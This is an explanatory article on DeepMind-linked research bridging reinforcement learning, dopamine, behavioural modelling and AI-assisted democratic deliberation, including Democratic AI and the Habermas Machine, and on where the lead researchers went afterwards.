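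A different explanation places the asymmetry in the striatum. Cells there with D1 dopamine receptors learn mostly from positive errors and cells with D2 receptors mostly from negative ones, so the D1 cells acquire high estimates and the D2 cells low ones. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) compares two versions of this idea. In one, the D1 and D2 pathways each have their own prediction error, while in the other, the brain combines the two estimates and sends the same error to both pathways. The second version challenges the 2020 theory more seriously, because the striatum could then learn something about the spread of rewards even if every dopamine neuron sent the same signal.

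Strong evidence now shows that the brain represents more than the average reward, and Lowet's experiment links that representation to dopamine. No one has yet proven that the brain learns this representation from the differences between dopamine neurons.

### The 2020 review

In July 2020 Botvinick, Wang, Dabney, Miller and Kurth-Nelson set out a wider research programme in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*. Neuroscientists had already used deep networks to study perception, and reinforcement learning to study reward. Botvinick and colleagues argued that combining the two gives neuroscience new hypotheses, because the combined system has effects that neither part produces alone. Rewards change how the network represents the world, which in turn changes what it can learn from later rewards.

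They proposed six areas for research:

- **Representation learning.** An image classifier groups pictures by label, but an Atari agent groups screens by what they mean for its score. Neuroscientists could look for similar effects of reward in the brain.
- **Model-based learning.** Some agents plan with a model of the world they have learned. Others, like the team's network on the two-step task, seem to plan although nobody designed them to.
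- **Memory.** Besides using replay and ongoing activity, some agents can look up particular episodes, and the brain may combine these kinds of memory in similar ways.
- **Exploration.** In a rich environment the same scene almost never recurs exactly, so an agent that seeks novelty needs a way to judge what counts as new.
- **Cognitive control.** In some hierarchical systems, the level that sets goals pays a cost whenever it overrides the level that carries them out, much as people find it an effort to override a habit.
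- **Social cognition.** Agents that train together must compete, cooperate and predict one another's behaviour.

The review also described weaknesses. Rewards are often rare. A chess program, for example, receives only one per game, which gives it little information about its opening moves. Representations shaped only by reward may also be useless for a new task. The review also discussed how much practice such systems need, noting that newer methods learned faster than DQN and that people bring a lifetime of experience to a new game.

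At the time this was more a plan than a survey of results. The authors acknowledged that few studies had yet applied deep reinforcement learning directly to brain data. The two studies they chose to illustrate its distinctive effects, one on prefrontal cortex and one on dopamine, were their own.

In 2024 Diego Aldarondo, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues at Harvard, working with DeepMind researchers including Botvinick, extended the approach to movement by building a virtual rat. They used deep reinforcement learning to train a network to make a simulated body copy the recorded movements of real rats. The network's activity predicted activity in the rats' motor cortex and striatum better than measurements of the movements themselves did. The network had to compute the forces that would produce each movement, so the match suggests that these brain regions perform a related computation.

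### Reading a rat's strategy from its choices

Researchers usually explain an animal's choices by proposing a strategy, writing it as equations and checking how well it predicts the data. This works only if they think of the right strategy. A recurrent network can learn to predict the choices without a proposed strategy, but its workings are hard to interpret.

*Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), by Miller, Eckstein, Botvinick and Kurth-Nelson, describes a network that predicts each choice from up to five internal variables. These variables carry information from one trial to the next. A separate small network updates each one, so a researcher can inspect the update rules one at a time.

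To keep the model simple, the researchers made remembering costly. Each variable z passes through a bottleneck, a channel that adds random noise:

z̃ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean m × z and spread σ

If m is 0 and σ is 1, the output is pure noise, no information passes and the cost is zero. The cost rises as the output departs from that noise. For example, a channel that transmits a value of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 costs ½ × (1² + 0.1² − 1 − ln 0.1²), or about 2.3. The inputs to each update rule have bottlenecks of their own. Training minimises the total:

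error in predicting choices + β × cost of all the bottlenecks

The network therefore keeps a piece of information only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping it. A larger β produces a simpler model, usually with some loss of accuracy.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial agents whose strategies they knew. One agent kept a running value for each of two levers. The trained network used only two of its five memory channels. Each channel tracked one lever's value and changed only when the agent chose that lever. For another agent, the network correctly found one variable that tracked reward regardless of the choice and another that depended on the choice, the reward and the first variable.

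They then turned to data from 20 rats choosing between two options with drifting odds. Miller, Botvinick and Carlos Brody had already put considerable effort into modelling these data. In their three-part model, rats tended to seek recent rewards, repeat their choices and, over a much longer period, show a kind of gambler's fallacy. The new networks predicted the choices about as well as both this model and a conventional recurrent network, and slightly better than the three-part model at the lowest β.

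For one rat, the simplest network had a single variable that mixed seeking reward with repeating choices. Lowering β added a slow variable for repetition. Lowering it again added a third, even slower variable that changed how the other two were updated, which the human-made model did not include. Neuroscientists could look for this third variable in the brain, but it may belong to just one of several descriptions that fit the rat's behaviour, and whether it appears depends partly on the β a researcher chooses. Miller and colleagues described the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which still need experiments to test them. The method also needs large datasets.

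Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) also worked on this problem in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, but kept their models readable by using very few units instead of a penalty on information. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* (2025) extended the DeepMind method to people learning a more complex task with hidden structure.

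### The lab under Miller and Kurth-Nelson

Miller and Kurth-Nelson now co-lead the Neuroscience Lab at Google DeepMind, according to Ruby Balcombe on the website Science Entrepreneur. Much of the lab's recent work continues the search for better models of behaviour.

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) started with a familiar reinforcement learning model and replaced its parts with neural networks one by one. Each network could learn almost any version of its part, so the researchers could see which assumptions limited the original model. The data came from a reward-learning game with more than 800 participants. The models that predicted people well needed separate, flexible memories of past events. The researchers concluded that the findings cast doubt on a popular class of models in which a learner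 only adjusts a few reward predictions.

This result suggests that prediction errors explain less of human learning than many models imply, which is awkward for a field that the lab's own members helped to build. It fits the team's earlier argument that much fast learning depends on memory. Because the study measured choices and not neurons, it does not refute the prediction error theory of dopamine.

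The lab has also begun to use language models to write theories. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch, a DeepMind tool that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score best. They scored each program on how well it predicted choices. The resulting programs did better than the best existing models for humans, rats and fruit flies. Dabney, Miller and Eckstein were among the authors, but Botvinick was not.

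A program's advantage over a network is that a scientist can read it line by line, but a program that fits well can still be long and obscure. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) presents a related system, DataDIVER, that rewards programs for being short as well as accurate. The researchers reanalysed existing data and found support for some of the programs' new predictions.

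### Did neuroscience change the direction of AI?

In 2020 Botvinick predicted that neuroscience would soon be "pelting AI researchers with insights" that might change the direction of their work. The problem he expected to matter most was that AI systems "blatantly" lacked the human ability to switch between tasks and pick up new ones quickly. He thought solving it would lead researchers towards abstraction and cognitive control, which are close to what the prefrontal cortex does.

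The best argument in his favour is that influence of this kind is slow and easy to overlook, so six years may be too short to judge it. Balcombe traces the convolutional networks behind modern computer vision to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual system, which engineers took decades to make full use of. Reinforcement learning drew heavily on animal research and is now a standard part of training language models.

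Methods for studying minds have also become useful for studying AI. Botvinick had noticed AI researchers taking an interest in the experimental methods of cognitive psychology. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind tool that evolves programs, to model how people and language models played a repeated game against simple bots. The strongest language models won more often than people, and the evolved programs suggested that they kept more complex models of their opponents. AI developers can use work like this to learn how a system differs from a person beyond its win rate.

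The case against the prediction is stronger. Large-scale training on text gave language models much of the flexibility that Botvinick said was missing, without guidance from a new discovery about the prefrontal cortex. Balcombe's examples of brain research shaping AI, from vision to experience replay, all date from before 2020, and the article places the next such contribution in the future. The most visible ideas in DeepMind's neuroscience lab since then have been distributional learning, information bottlenecks and programs written by language models, all of which came from AI research and then helped to explain brains or behaviour.

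The prediction has not come true so far. Neuroscience and psychology have given AI researchers better ways to examine their systems, but there is little sign that discoveries about the brain have changed how researchers build those systems.

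## From brains to human values, and where the people went

While some of the team worked on dopamine, others were moving away from studying the brain. In October 2019 Botvinick told Hartle he was exploring how AI could help people cooperate and make better decisions in their own interests, without coercing or deceiving them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast the next year, he said people in his group had "pivoted pretty hard" from cognitive psychology and neuroscience to experiments on how people and agents interact. They were also reading economics, political theory and social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

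Botvinick had been asking himself what AI research was for. If it was meant to improve people's lives, researchers needed to find out what people want, which is difficult even for one person. People want help with some things but also get satisfaction from doing things themselves. Two people may want different things from the same agent, and engineering alone cannot settle whose wishes should count. It troubled him that only a small group had the skills to build these systems, when everyone had a stake in what a better world would mean.

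He considered research on preventing harm "hugely important", but thought the need to work out what success would look like was less obvious. The group tried to avoid writing position papers on the subject and wanted to run experiments, even if they were only "first small steps".

### An agent that competes for votes

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose the rules of a game or institution so that people acting within it reach a good outcome. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues asked in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) whether a learning agent could find rules that people would vote for.

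They used an investment game for four players. In each round, one player, the "head", receives 10 coins, and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Everyone then decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a set of rules determines how to divide it.

If the rules divide the fund equally, each coin a player contributes earns the group 1.6 coins but returns only 0.4 to that player. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by holding back. The researchers compared three ways of dividing the fund:

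- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets an equal share.
- **Libertarian:** everyone gets back 1.6 times their own contribution.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 2 counts for more than giving 5 out of 10.

If the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the other three each contribute both of their coins, the fund is worth 11 × 1.6 = 17.6 coins.

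| Rule | Head player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player ends the round with 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 coins, but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. In an experiment with 756 people, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat, which left less for everyone to share.

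Training an agent on live games would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers used data from earlier games to train recurrent networks that imitated human players. Like the people they imitated, these virtual players tended to vote for whichever rule paid them more relative to their starting coins. A reinforcement learning agent then learned to divide the fund in ways that won more of these votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest rival. The researchers could then test the agent on people and use the new data to improve the virtual players and train the agent again.

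In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the agent's rules and ten under one of the traditional rules, then voted for the set of rules they wanted to play under again for money. The agent won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. But when starting coins were most unequal, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from a tie.

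The agent had no memory of earlier rounds, so the researchers could plot its whole policy on a chart. It broadly followed the liberal egalitarian rule but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. This made up for unequal starts and penalised free riders. The researchers then gave 61 former players about an hour's training as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Among 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the agent to these human referees.

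An agent trained to win votes could sacrifice a minority, in this case the one rich player. A second agent, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own returns, did almost exactly that when players started with unequal numbers of coins. It paid mainly the three poorer players, so the rich player stopped contributing and everyone lost. Of 736 people who tried both agents, 57.2% preferred the original.

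In this game, though, the rich player could protect themselves by withholding money, a power many real minorities lack. Koster and colleagues acknowledged that the method could favour a majority in other settings. They suggested writing protections for minorities into the agent's objective, but did not test this. They rejected the idea of "AI government" and presented the method as a way to develop policies, with elected representatives still deciding whether to adopt them.

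Raphael Koster was the first author. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), credits Summerfield and Botvinick with supervising the project and lists both among the eight people who conceived it, carried it out and wrote it up. Both also contributed to *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of similar uses of machine learning in auctions and taxes.

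### Drafting a statement that opponents can accept

Players in the investment game could express a preference with a single vote, but political disagreements also involve reasons. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions would endorse.

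The researchers started with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. During the study, 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups, wrote opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. The model drafted statements from these opinions, and participants rated each draft for quality and for how much they agreed with it.

The researchers trained the model further on the drafts that people rated highest for quality. They also trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how strongly a person would agree with a draft, given that person's written opinion. For each new question, the system wrote 16 drafts, predicted everyone's agreement with each one and chose the draft with the highest score for the group:

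W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u is each person's predicted agreement, n is the size of the group and α sets how much weight goes to the people who agree least. When α is 0, the score is the ordinary average. As α grows, the score approaches the lowest predicted agreement in the group. The case α = 1 has a separate formula.

Suppose four people's predicted agreement is 7, 7, 7 and 2 for one draft, and 5 each for another. A formula based on the average would choose the first draft, by 5.75 to 5, while one based on the lowest score would choose the second, by 5 to 2. But changing α in the experiments made no reliable difference to how much the average participant or the strongest dissenter agreed with the chosen draft, so the experiments did not show that the choice of formula protected minorities.

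Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a Chinchilla model given only instructions or examples more than 70% of the time. The group disagreed at the outset in about half of the rounds, and in 40.8% of those, at least one of the system's statements won some agreement from every member. The system's best statement also beat the best-liked opinion from another participant 65% of the time, but this is a weak comparison because those people were giving their own views rather than looking for a compromise.

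A model could do well by writing bland statements that almost anyone would accept. To check for this, the researchers secretly left out one or two people's opinions when generating some drafts. The people left out agreed with those drafts 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The system was therefore responding to what particular people had written.

Michiel Bakker and colleagues warned that confident writers might gain too much influence, and that someone could present a statement as unanimous when it was not. Bakker, Martin Chadwick and Hannah Sheahan jointly led the project. The paper credits Botvinick with helping to conceive the project, but not with designing the experiments, analysing the data or writing.

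### The Habermas Machine

The next version let people criticise a draft and compared the system with human mediators. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works like a mediator who talks to each party in private and then proposes a text:

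1. Each member of a group, usually of five, spends five minutes writing an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these rankings to choose a winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
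5. Each person writes a private critique. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the participants rank.
6. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes. The researchers switched from scores to rankings partly because averaging scores assumes that a 6 means the same thing to everyone and would reward people who exaggerate. They combined the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs and prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

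To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the mediators' 105. Length affected the ratings, but people still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers controlled for it.

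Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the article's summary mentions greater "perceived fairness".

In three groups of experiments, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but the system used them for only some of the statements. People still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

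Opinions also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side (an 80–20 split scores 60), rose by about eight points on average. It did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the increase may be due more to the procedure than to the AI.

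### Did it protect minorities?

Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis model to estimate how much majority and minority opinions contributed to a statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the critique round gave minorities more influence over the text.

Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In rounds where the group initially disagreed, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that people moved simply because they saw more statements leaning towards the majority. The minority could influence the wording of a statement but could not veto it.

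Most of the 5,734 participants came from a crowdsourcing site. For a final test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The group discussed nine questions in three weekly online sessions in April and May 2023. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Views on Brexit did not change.

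The researchers found no evidence that a slant in the AI's statements had caused these shifts. But the sessions left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of a normal citizens' assembly, and the system does not check facts, so people may have agreed more without being better informed.

Michael Henry Tessler and Bakker jointly led the study. Botvinick had a larger part than in 2022. He helped conceive the project, supervised it with Summerfield and helped write the paper.

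### Is agreeing on a text the same as deliberating?

Some critics say the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas did not say that people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Users of the system never speak to one another, whereas BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

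Tessler and colleagues addressed part of this in the original paper, writing that a group statement can set out several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement without sharing every opinion in it. They also wanted the system to be one part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants.

In a 2026 essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, Tessler and others conceded that private mediation may not build trust or empathy, and that nobody yet knows whether agreements will last without them. They pointed out that participants in the experiments usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressured. This defends mediation better when a group's main task is to agree on a document than when former opponents will have to work together afterwards.

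Another concern is that, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes, the system infers people's preferences instead of asking for them directly. Participants vote on the finalists but never see the drafts that the reward model rejected. The 2026 essay acknowledges that the predictions could be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. It suggests letting participants see and correct the predictions, but this is still only a proposal.

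The case for using AI is largely that it could work with many people at once, but the experiments used groups of at most five. The essay describes how 1,000 residents might use the system. They would start at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. Without such checks, a system designed to win approval from a very large group could produce statements that are bland or express opinions nobody held.

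Even with more capacity, deliberation would still take up participants' time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that they have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. That would leave people with even less of the direct contact that critics want. People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, though the study did not test how they reacted to an AI's actual statements.

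### Where Summerfield and Botvinick went

Summerfield left DeepMind at the end of 2023 and became research director at the British government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. An undated University of Oxford profile, *Christopher Summerfield*, still lists him in that post but uses the institute's former name, the AI Safety Institute, so it may be out of date. He kept his professorship at Oxford, where his group studies how people learn and make decisions. The group uses neural networks both as models of the mind and as tools to help people cooperate and find agreement.

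Botvinick moved into policy while still at DeepMind, where he was senior technology and policy adviser as well as senior director of research, according to iCivics. He was also affiliated with Yale Law School by October 2024, when the Habermas Machine paper came out, and is now a senior fellow there.

In March 2026 Anthropic announced that Botvinick was joining the new Anthropic Institute to lead its work on AI and the rule of law. The institute studies how powerful AI will affect jobs, security, the legal system and society. Anthropic says the institute will have information that only the builders of advanced AI have, and promises candid reporting, but the institute is part of a company with a commercial interest in the technology it studies.

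Botvinick now works mainly on how AI could damage democracy. According to the publisher's summary, *AI and Political Freedom* (Botvinick, 2026) argues that people worried about AI and people worried about democratic decline have seldom connected the two problems. Mass unemployment caused by AI could make voters more receptive to authoritarian leaders. Security crises could give governments an excuse to abuse emergency powers, and intelligence agencies could use AI for politically motivated surveillance. He wants to strengthen existing institutions first and eventually rethink how democracy works, giving citizens richer and more engaging ways to take part.
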